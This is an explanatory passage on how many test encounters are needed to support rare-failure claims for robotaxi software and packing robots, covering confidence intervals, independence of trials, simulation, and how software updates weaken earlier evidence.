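To show that its new software enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes it comes across, a robotaxi company would need 2,995 encounters without an entry. If the cars enter one closed lane during the test, the number needed rises to about 4,740. Even software with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, has a 26% chance of entering at least one closed lane in 2,995 encounters.

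The same arithmetic applies to the robots that packed phones. Their 98.3% success rate came from 118 successes in 120 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 94% to 99.5%. The new policy is clearly better than the earlier one, but its true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

Encounters count fully as evidence only if they are independent and resemble future ones. Having 3,000 cars pass the same row of cones on the same night provides much less evidence than encounters with 3,000 different closures, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. Simulated closures can add to the number, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces what makes real closures difficult.

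Every update also weakens the evidence collected so far, because that evidence is about the old version. A fleet that meets 20 different closures a night needs about 150 nights to reach 2,995. If it gets new driving software every month, each version meets only about 600 closures, enough to support a claim of 1 in 200. The company can carry over some earlier evidence by running the new version on recordings of past closures and confirming it makes the same decisions, but those recordings include only the kinds of closure the fleet has already met.
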